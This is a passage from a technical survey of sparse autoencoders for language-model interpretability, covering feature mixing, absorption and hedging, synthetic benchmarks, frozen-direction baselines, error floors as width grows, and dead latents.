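Tilting a latent slightly towards a wrong feature can lower the squared error. Suppose the latent for feature $i$ tilts by $\varepsilon$ towards feature $j$, and both features have strength 1. If both are active but the L0 limit stops the latent for $j$ from firing, the tilt lowers the squared error from 1 to $(1-\varepsilon)^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$, a reduction of about $2\varepsilon$. The tilt adds only about $\varepsilon^2$ if $j$ is absent, and about $2\varepsilon^2$ if both latents fire. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the error falls by 0.198 in the first case and rises by about 0.01 and 0.02 in the other two. As long as the limit sometimes stops an active feature's latent from firing, however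 rarely, a small enough tilt lowers the average error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, for any number of perpendicular features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the squared error if some inputs have more active features than the SAE may activate latents.

The theorem doesn't fully match their experiments. It predicts a tilt between any two features that occur together, even independent ones, and the tilt is always towards the other feature when strengths are positive. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on five perpendicular features with a true L0 of 2, starting from the correct dictionary but with L0 set to 1.8. One feature was correlated with the other four. The latents for those four gained a positive component of that feature when the correlation was positive and a negative component when it was negative, and they did not mix at all when it was zero. The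 mismatch probably arises because the theorem leaves out biases. A bias can supply a feature's average contribution, and a tilt then helps only if the presence of one feature predicts whether the other is present.

Negative mixing could be common in language models, because most pairs of topics rarely appear together. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

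They also tested 50 features in 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true directions had 4.88. Researchers usually compare types of SAE by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and such a plot would rank the correct SAE below the wrong one. Setting L0 too high, at 18, also produced mixed latents, but many others remained correct, whereas at an L0 of 5 every latent was affected. SAEs whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training never fully recovered, while those whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features.

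Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose testing for it indirectly, using the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. Mixing puts the same features into many latents, which makes their directions more alike. In the toy data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the test suggests an L0 of around 200 to 250, and classifiers that used a few latents also performed best near that range. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. Some curves have broad minima, so the test is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the right one.

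### Hedging and absorption

Once the first latent in the two-feature example tilts, the second never fires. Deleting it would change nothing, so the same numbers apply to an SAE with only one latent. That SAE shows feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents to represent every feature mixes a missing feature into the latents of features correlated with it. If "barking" has no latent and usually occurs with "dog", the latent for "dog" will point partly towards "barking". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard mixing at low L0 as a version of the same fault. When they trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the latents contained components of the rarer features even when L0 was right for the 25 most common ones.

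Feature absorption arises when one feature never occurs without another. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, gives the example of "dog" and "animal". The correct code for a dog activates both latents. An SAE can activate only one by learning a latent for "dog" that already includes "animal", and another for "animal except dog".

If the two features are perpendicular and have strength 1, the "dog" latent points halfway between them and fires at 1.41. The reconstruction is exact and uses one active latent instead of two, and the L1 penalty applies to a total activation of 1.41 instead of 2. The "animal" latent doesn't fire on dogs, so anyone who used it to find animals would miss every dog.

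With one active latent per input, the same kind of dictionary would reduce the squared error to zero in the earlier two-feature example, because there too the second feature never occurs without the first. One latent would point along the first feature and the other halfway between the two. Under the same limit, the squared error is 0.154 with the tilted latent and 0.4 with the correct dictionary.

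### SynthSAEBench

Real dictionaries are likely to have both absorption and hedging. *SynthSAEBench* provides data that can produce both, and its feature directions overlap, unlike those in the perpendicular examples. About two-thirds of its 16,384 features belong to trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. This structure creates the conditions for absorption. The recommended width of 4,096 leaves most features without a latent, which encourages hedging. Feature frequencies range from 0.05 to 40 per cent of inputs.

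Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on 200 million samples each, at L0 values from 15 to 45. Besides variance explained, they used two scores that require known features:

- The direction match pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosines between their directions. They call this the MCC, but it differs from the MCC in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments, which compares activation values.
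- The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction. It is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present).

The ranking by variance explained was almost the reverse of the other two. SAEs that use matching pursuit as their encoder reconstructed best but had poor direction matches and F1 scores. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but scored highest on both of the other measures, with a peak F1 of about 0.88. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs were similar to each other on all three. (BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary from one input to the next.)

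A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation several times, using its first 128 latents, its first 512, its first 2,048 and then all of them. The early latents have to work without the later, more specific ones, so a latent for "animal" is less likely to exclude dogs. The extra demands also make the full reconstruction worse, so ranking SAEs by variance explained alone would penalize the design that recovers features best.

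Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the feature directions overlap more. All the SAEs had an L0 of 25. For most SAE types, variance explained fell as overlap increased. For matching pursuit SAEs, variance explained rose, while the direction match and F1 fell.

Matching pursuit benefits from having many directions to choose from in a small space. The best of 4,096 random directions would capture about 5 per cent of the squared length of a random vector in 256 dimensions, but only about 0.9 per cent in 1,536 dimensions. Matching pursuit picks 25 directions for each input, so in a small space it can remove a good deal of error without finding the features that produced the activation.

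Stronger correlations between features had a similar but milder effect. Variance explained rose for every type except Matryoshka, and F1 fell slightly. Hedging would produce this pattern, since a latent that mixes correlated features reconstructs more when those features occur together more often.

### The same variance explained from different dictionaries

A narrow SAE has fewer latents than there are features, but recovery can also be poor when the width is sufficient. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave their SAEs the correct width and L0.

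When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

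In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the features those three recovered were among the most common.

Common features account for much more of the data than rare ones, so the 7 to 9 per cent is less bad than it sounds. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8 per cent of features make up about 55 per cent of all feature occurrences. An SAE that learned only those could explain a large part of the variance with correct features.

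The most common 43 per cent of features make up nearly 99 per cent of occurrences, so TopK had learned directions for almost everything that usually appears, yet it explained the same share of variance as the other three types. Its remaining error probably comes mostly from the encoder. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference in a simple one-pass reading is about 0.44 of a feature's strength. Much of the other types' error must involve directions they never learned.

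Plascencia reports an even wider gap between reconstruction and recovery. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with up to eight active on average, and some features occurred only alongside a partner. Plascencia trained 200 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty across ten settings. By a rough calculation from the reported losses, they explained at least 99.8 per cent of the variance on average in every setting. No SAE recovered the full dictionary, and in the best setting only 3.6 per cent of features had their own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference, and another 3,300 SAEs trained with a more common optimiser did no better.

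However, the SAEs in this experiment were barely sparse. In several settings, nearly half the latents were active on a typical input. With 256 latents, that is about 120 active at once, almost twice the number of dimensions, and an SAE with that many active latents can reconstruct almost anything. The result is a warning about L1 SAEs that fail to become sparse, but it is weaker evidence about SAEs with a firm limit on L0.

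Plascencia also looked for the merged directions that absorption would produce and found none. For two features, theory predicts that the best dictionary under an L1 penalty has one latent for the parent and one for the combination of parent and child. The trained SAEs learned neither this dictionary nor the correct one.

### Frozen directions on a language model

Researchers cannot score recovery on a language model, so they judge SAEs by how well the latents support interpretation, classification and editing. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether such scores require a learned dictionary at all. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with one component restricted to random values:

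- In the frozen decoder version, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values.
- In the soft-frozen decoder version, each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- In the frozen encoder version, the encoder directions stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder can learn.

The results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, were:

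| Version | Variance explained | Classification accuracy from one latent | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In a fourth test, one language model wrote a description of each latent and another used the description to predict when the latent would fire. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics cannot be used to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the metrics rather than a verdict on SAEs.

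The baselines are less random than their names suggest. A latent in the soft-frozen version can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature, so the constraint leaves room for a lot of learning. Both decoder baselines also train the encoder, which determines when a latent fires, and descriptions and classification scores depend on when latents fire. For the frozen decoder results in the table, Korznikov and colleagues also drew the random directions to match the covariance of real activations. With uniformly random directions, variance explained was only 0.430.

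The frozen encoder is therefore the fairest comparison for tests of when latents fire, and it did clearly worse than the trained SAE. Only about 30 per cent of its latents had description scores above 0.7. Its classification accuracy was 0.638, where guessing gives 0.5, so it achieved a little over 60 per cent of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

The causal editing score needs a similar correction. It averages success at changing one attribute, such as the country a city is in, with success at leaving the city's other attributes alone. An edit that did nothing should score about 0.5. Even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 in the other two layers tested, so similar scores from frozen versions in those layers provide little evidence.

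Variance explained separated trained from frozen SAEs better than the other metrics. The difference was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons, compared with 21 for classification and 20 for editing. The soft-frozen SAE in the table left 45 per cent more variance unexplained than the trained one, so learning does improve reconstruction. But the soft-frozen SAE still explained 79 per cent of the variance, even though its directions had to stay close to random ones.

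Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, 2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that the latents were about as interpretable as those from trained models, with broadly similar results on other measures of SAE quality. Some of these latents may track real properties of the text, but high scores on such measures are not evidence that the model learned to represent those properties.

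### Whether other benchmarks can fill the gap

Replacing variance explained with other benchmarks does not necessarily avoid misleading results. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of the measures in SAEBench and found serious problems with two, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. The first removes the latents most important to a classifier for one category and tests whether this harms that classifier more than the classifiers for related categories. The second starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on an irrelevant property and tests whether removing a few latents corrects it.

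When 500 latents were removed, scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as SAEs trained for longer, as though training made the SAEs worse. On SynthSAEBench data, Chanin built an ideal SAE whose latents exactly matched the 4,096 most common features. It scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal at the standard setting. Targeted probe perturbation scores at that metric's standard setting had practically no correlation with how closely the latents' directions matched those of the true features.

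Classification accuracy from a few latents tracked the direction match better. With 16 latents, the correlation between them was 0.82 when the target combined two or three features, only some of which were within the SAE's capacity. When the target was a single common feature, nearly every trained SAE scored above 99 per cent, even though their direction matches ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so this easier test cannot separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. A newer version of the classification test, with 113 datasets instead of five, was the most reliable of the six measures.

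Small differences between SAEs are harder to detect. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three random seeds each and computed 34 scores. Only seven scores could reliably distinguish differences between the designs from chance variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction error is thus among the most precise measures available, even though it can be lower for the wrong dictionary. Most measures that test the features more directly are too noisy to distinguish between similar SAEs.

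### How far the synthetic results carry over

Real activations may be quite different from the synthetic data used in tests with known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso answer this objection by calling *SynthSAEBench* a minimum standard, because an SAE that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to succeed on a language model, where some features may not be directions. The argument holds only if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in other ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the amount of overlap to resemble that of a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but the figure of a billion is a guess.

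The smaller tests are harder in at least one respect, because their features interfere more with each other. By the formula for random directions, typical interference is 0.21 of a feature's strength in SynthSAEBench, about 0.33 in Plascencia's data when no features are nested, and 0.44 in Korznikov and colleagues' data. TopK's advantage also seems to depend on the setting. On Gemma-2-2B, frozen versions of TopK remained competitive with the trained version, as they did for other types.

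Recovery scores also depend on the rule for matching latents to features and on the number of latents. In Plascencia's best setting, which had 512 latents, 3.6 per cent of features matched a latent at a cosine threshold of 0.95, and about 13 per cent would have matched at 0.90. With 256 latents, only 0.1 per cent matched at 0.95.

The choice of rule may even affect which type of SAE comes out ahead. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on SynthSAEBench data and measured recovery as the average, over true features, of the cosine with the nearest latent. With $k = 20$, the results were:

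| SAE type | Variance explained | Average best cosine |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Here the two rankings agree, and Matryoshka comes last in both, although it had the best direction match in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments. Their score covers only as many features as the SAE has latents, so unlike an average over all true features, it does not penalise an SAE for features it has no room to learn. The two groups also trained their SAEs differently, so the difference in scoring may not fully explain why Matryoshka's results differ. Either way, better reconstruction sometimes goes with better recovery, and the synthetic tests do not establish that the two are generally opposed.

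### Wrong directions in an error budget

The entry for wrong directions in an error budget can be negative. In the 50-feature data at an L0 of 5, replacing the learned dictionary with the true one raises the squared error from 2.73 to 4.88, so the entry is −2.15. A researcher who kept only repairs that lowered the error would reject the true dictionary.

Correcting a tilted latent can lower the error instead of raising it if the researcher first relaxes the limit on L0. In the two-feature example, the correction raises the average error from 0.154 to 0.4 when only one latent can fire. When two can fire and the researcher solves for the best non-negative code, it lowers the error from 0.123 to zero. The tilt helps only in the first case, where it compensates for the limit.

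Absorption may not show up in the error budget. If an SAE reconstructs a dog exactly, there is no error to divide, and neither a better encoder nor a projection of the error vector would reveal that the "animal" latent fails to fire on dogs. Detecting absorption or measuring the amount of hedging requires evidence about the latents themselves, because reconstruction loss alone cannot show either.

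On synthetic data, the direction match and F1 provide that evidence. On a language model, a researcher can train SAEs at several values of L0 and measure how much their decoder directions overlap. They can also test individual latents on labelled examples of a broad category and its subcategories. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three frozen versions alongside any new type of SAE, on the same data and with several random seeds, and reporting the gap on each metric separately. A large gap is evidence that learning contributed to the score, but it does not identify which features the SAE learned.

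## Missing features, dense structure and dead latents

If features are missing from a dictionary, a wider dictionary should reconstruct activations better. Researchers estimate how much is missing by measuring how much the error falls as width grows. They also search dictionaries for concepts that the model has been shown to represent.

### Known concepts without a latent

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) searched for latents representing particular concepts in SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent from the texts on which it fired. A human rater judged whether the explanation specifically named the concept as the main thing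 the latent responds to.

Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60 per cent of them. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. A name usually had a latent only if it was common, and the frequency required was similar in all four categories. In each SAE, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

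The search has several weaknesses. Templeton and colleagues counted names by matching text, so the verb "lead" counted as the metal. The SAEs' training text resembled Claude's own, so the results cannot show whether a concept lacks a latent because it was rare in Claude's training text or in the SAEs'. A concept without its own latent may also be partly present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Because the missing concepts are rare, even a long list of them may account for little of the average squared error.

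### New latents and finer latents

Only some of the extra latents in a wider SAE capture features that a narrower SAE missed. Others are finer versions of latents the narrower SAE already has. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two with a method called stitching, which inserts a latent from the wide SAE into the narrower one and measures the squared error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked. If it rises, the narrower SAE already represented that information and the combined reconstruction now contains it twice.

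Testing every combination would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues classified latents by their cosine similarity to the nearest direction in the narrower SAE. They counted a latent as new if this similarity was below 0.7 in SAEs for GPT-2, or below 0.4 in Gemma Scope. They chose both thresholds after exploring the data, and the classification is approximate. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 were new compared with an SAE of 768 latents, and the other 879 were similar to latents in the narrower SAE.

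One of the new latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the narrower SAE have a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. On inputs where this latent fires, the narrower SAE's squared error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The wider SAE's error also rises on these inputs, from 2.23 to 2.52, even though it has the latent. About half of the narrower SAE's extra error therefore seems to come from these inputs being harder to reconstruct, and the other half from the missing latent.

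Wider SAEs can also lower the error by using latents for combinations of features that a smaller SAE already represents. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, which leaves an active latent free to reconstruct something else. The error then falls at the same L0, although the dictionary contains no new feature.

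Leask and colleagues looked for latents that combine several features by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE had 2,304 directions and used about four of them to reconstruct each latent's decoder direction, which explained 55 per cent of the variance. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Because a wider SAE can reduce error by adding combined latents like this one, the fall in error with width is an unreliable measure of how many features were missing.

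### The fall in error with width

The GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained show a typical decline:

| Latents | L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Gao and colleagues describe such curves with a power law and a constant:

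$$L(n) = e + c\,n^{-\alpha} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of latents, $e$ is the floor, and $c\,n^{-\alpha}$ is the width term. Doubling $n$ multiplies the width term by $2^{-\alpha}$ and leaves the floor unchanged. A simple error budget would assign the width term to missing features and the floor to the dense component.

Three points are enough to solve for the three unknowns, but the resulting division is unstable. The SAEs with 6,144, 24,576 and 98,304 latents give an $\alpha$ of 0.33 and a floor of 0.81, which would be 71 per cent of the widest SAE's error. Those with 1,536, 12,288 and 98,304 latents give an $\alpha$ of 0.42 and a floor of 0.91, which would be 80 per cent. The second result is less trustworthy because the narrowest SAE used for it also had a lower L0. Both floors may include error from undertraining, since all eight SAEs were trained on the same 300 million tokens regardless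 of width.

### What the floor contains

Curves with a floor fitted the data much better than curves without one, which Gao and colleagues did not expect. An arbitrarily wide SAE can reconstruct any activation perfectly, even with one active latent, if it has a direction for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would contain no information about the model's features.

Their tentative explanation is that activations contain components with varying degrees of structure, the least structured of which resemble noise. They trained SAEs with 32 active latents on pure Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions, and the error fell as width increased with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small. At these rates, a thousandfold increase in width would remove 24 per cent of the error on noise and 83 per cent of an error that falls at GPT-2 small's rate. A component that shrinks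 so slowly looks much like a constant over the range of widths that researchers can train.

A fit can therefore produce a floor where none exists. Suppose the FVU at the starting width consists of 0.10 from noise, which falls with width with an exponent of 0.04, and 0.10 from missing features, which falls with an exponent of 0.3. The total is 0.200 at the starting width, 0.141 at ten times that width and 0.108 at a hundred times. Solving the law for these three points gives a floor of 0.066. The noise contributes 0.083 at the largest width, and its contribution would approach zero as the width kept growing. The fit puts part of the noise contribution in the width term and the rest in the constant.

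The floor also depends on the number of active latents. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted width and sparsity together:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k} .$$

The second term is the floor. With about a million latents, the formula gives these values:

| Active latents | Floor | Width term | Exponent $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.199 | 0.157 | 0.16 |
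| 128 | 0.177 | 0.100 | 0.22 |

A lower floor at 128 active latents is consistent with dense structure, because more active latents can reconstruct more of it. But the floor would also fall if some tokens had more than 32 ordinary features active at once, so we can't tell the cause from this change alone.

The floor's value is even less certain because another reasonable extrapolation in the same paper gives about half as much. When Gao and colleagues plotted error on GPT-4 activations against training compute instead of width, the fitted floor was 0.09. With unlimited compute, an SAE could be both unlimitedly wide and fully trained, so the two floors should agree at the same sparsity. A difference in sparsity cannot explain the gap, because the joint formula reaches 0.09 only at about 360,000 active latents.

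The floor would also include encoder errors that persist at every width and, in an SAE with an L1 penalty, shrinkage. It may therefore overstate dense structure, or it may understate it by leaving out the part that declines slowly with width. Engels and colleagues instead study dense structure using the nonlinear error, which stays roughly constant across widths.

There is a stronger theoretical reason to expect dense structure in the error of an L1 SAE. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* proves a bound for a dictionary that already contains every direction needed. Let the dense part be Gaussian variation with an average squared length of $b^2$, spread evenly over $m$ perpendicular directions. With an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, the average squared length of the recovered part is at most

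$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b} .$$

With $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the bound is 5.4 per cent of the dense part for 100 directions and less than 0.01 per cent for 400. The theorem covers a fixed dictionary with one latent per direction, so an enormous dictionary could still imitate dense structure with a separate latent for every input.

### Latents that pile up on a curved feature

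Some features occupy a curve or surface instead of a single direction, as in the circle of weekdays. Michaud and colleagues call these feature manifolds and ask how an SAE with $N$ latents should divide them among features. If feature $i$ occurs on a share $p_i$ of inputs and receives $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N ,$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on that feature alone. An ordinary feature needs one latent, and a second brings no benefit. The best SAE then learns the $N$ most common features. If their frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $i$ is a feature's rank, the error from the missing ones falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, which gives the width term a simple explanation.

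An SAE can keep adding latents to a curved feature. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as dozens of latents divided the circle into shorter and shorter arcs. Suppose the loss on such a feature is $n^{-0.1}$ when it has $n$ latents, and the feature occurs on a tenth of tokens. If it already has 1,000 latents, one more lowers the average loss by about $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 1000^{-1.1}$, or 0.000005. Using that latent for an ordinary feature of strength 1 that occurs less than once in 200,000 tokens would lower the loss by less, so the SAE reaches a lower loss by leaving that feature out and dividing the curve again.

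If every feature's loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$ and $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is instead smaller than $\alpha$, the number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ and the total loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, ten times as many latents would find only about 5.4 times as many features. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, a single curved feature caused a severe shortfall of this kind, and an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

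The error would fall smoothly in either case, which would look healthy. But in the second case, a researcher who assigned the width term to missing features would be wrong, because widening the SAE would mostly refine a feature it had already found. It isn't known whether trained SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows the feature frequencies or the shapes of the curves in real models. But in toy data from Michaud and colleagues, the loss levelled off after a few latents when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. If real curved features vary in strength like this, they may take up little of an SAE's capacity.

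### Features that an optimal dictionary leaves out

Limited width forces an SAE to omit features, but the L1 objective also restricts which ones it can omit. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy, assuming an L1 penalty and the best possible code for each input. Let $t$ be half the penalty's weight, which is the amount that the penalty deducts from an isolated latent. Suppose the error vector contains a missing feature with unit direction $u$, and let $\bar{s}$ be its strength minus the average and $\sigma^2$ its variance. For each latent, with direction $w$, the condition is

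$$\min \frac{t\,\bar{s}}{\sigma^2} \;\le\; -w^\top u \;\le\; \max \frac{t\,\bar{s}}{\sigma^2} ,$$

with the minimum and maximum taken over inputs on which that latent is off.

If a missing feature has strength 1 on 1 per cent of tokens, independently of the latents, and $t = 0.2$, the condition allows any cosine between $-20$ and 0.202. Cosines are never below $-1$, so the feature can stay in the error vector as long as its cosine with every latent is below about 0.2. Above that, a latent would begin to fire on it. Random directions in thousands of dimensions have much smaller cosines, so an optimal dictionary could leave out a great many unrelated features.

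Nested features behave differently. If a dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", "labrador" is always absent when the "dog" latent is off. The range in the condition then shrinks to a single value, and a perpendicular "labrador" direction does not satisfy the condition. The "dog" latent therefore has to tilt towards "labrador", much as in hedging. Dorrell also considers looser relations, such as a "yellow" feature that is strong in daytime scenes and weak otherwise. A "daytime" latent can leave "yellow" in the error vector unless the two directions point away from each other.

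Adding another latent to an L1 SAE cannot lower the loss once no input has an error vector longer than $t$. An extremely wide dictionary can reach this point by giving a separate latent to every direction in which activations lie from the bias. The reconstruction of every activation farther than $t$ from the bias still falls short by $t$, which is a squared error of 0.04 in the example. An L1 SAE's error floor can therefore consist entirely of shrinkage, even when the activations have no dense structure.

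These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. They also describe ideal codes, which a one-pass encoder only approximates. Dorrell tested the missing-features condition on GPT-2 SAEs trained on web text. The clearest violations appeared when the SAEs processed computer code, where latents that had encoded formatting in web text responded to whitespace. The error vector on unfamiliar text may therefore contain structure that an SAE trained on such text would have captured.

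### When a silent latent counts as dead

A latent that fires on a share $p$ of tokens has probability $(1-p)^N$, or about $e^{-pN}$, of never firing in a sample of $N$ independent tokens. In a sample of 10 million tokens, a latent that fires once per million tokens is almost certain to appear. One that fires once per 10 million has a 37 per cent chance of looking dead, and one that fires once per 100 million has a 90 per cent chance. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, the once-per-million latent would also have a 90 per cent chance of looking dead.

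If tokens were independent and a latent did not fire on any of $N$ tokens, we could conclude only, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fires on fewer than $3/N$ of tokens. Real tokens are not independent, because a latent for an obscure topic may fire 50 times in one document and never in the next thousand. This clustering makes it more likely that a latent with the same average rate will not fire in the sample, so not firing is weaker evidence that the latent is rare.

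Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this measure, about 2 per cent of latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35 per cent in the one with 4 million and 65 per cent in the one with 34 million. In the largest SAE, a concept that occurred just under once per 12 million tokens had an even chance of having a latent. A latent that fired once per 12 million tokens would have a 43 per cent chance of being counted as dead, so some of the 65 per cent may have been rare rather than dead.

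The cut-off can also affect training. Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss counts a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens, then starts training it on the remaining error. The same would happen to a working latent for a very rare feature, so the cut-off sets a rough lower limit on a latent's firing rate.

### Why latents die

A latent that never fires receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it cannot learn to fire. In some models, most latents are dead before training begins. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traces this to dimensions with a large, nearly constant value on every token. These differ from massive activations, which occur on only a few tokens.

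Suppose one dimension is always near 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with an encoder weight of 0.01 on the large dimension gets a constant boost of 10 and fires on everything. A latent with a weight of −0.01 gets a constant −10 and never fires. In general, if $\mu$ is the mean activation and $w_i$ the latent's encoder direction, the reading before the activation rule is

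$$w_i^\top x = \underbrace{w_i^\top \mu}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{w_i^\top (x-\mu)}_{\text{varies with the input}} .$$

Simon and colleagues measure the problem by $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each dimension. If the variation is roughly normal, the share of latents that are negative on every one of $N$ inputs at the start of training is

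$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The sample size appears here too. With $\gamma = 5$, the formula gives 20 per cent dead on 100,000 inputs and 15 per cent on 10 million. As $\gamma$ grows, the share approaches one half.

More latents die in TopK SAEs, because a latent with a positive reading may still never rank among the $k$ largest. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, the share of dead latents can approach 99.2 per cent. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with death from negative readings and 0.89 with death from the TopK limit.

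Training revives the two groups at different speeds. In experiments on synthetic data, latents excluded by the TopK limit mostly recovered within 200,000 steps, as the dominant latents weakened. Latents with negative readings recovered only as the decoder bias, which the encoder subtracts from its input, slowly approached the mean. With $\gamma$ at 30 or above, 75 to 90 per cent of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

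Dead latents seem to matter little for language models. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, at a layer near the middle. The most latents died on models of proteins and images. With the same configuration, almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72 per cent died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules.

Chaudhry and colleagues propose another cause, which they call feature starvation. When several dictionary directions nearly coincide, a small change in the activation can move the best L1 code from one latent to another. A one-pass encoder cannot reproduce these jumps, and some latents end up with negative readings and no gradient. They tested the effect of overlap on synthetic data with 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions. Few latents in TopK SAEs died when the directions were independent, but 97.7 per cent died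 at an L0 of 16 when a strong shared component made the directions overlap heavily.

### Repairs and their results

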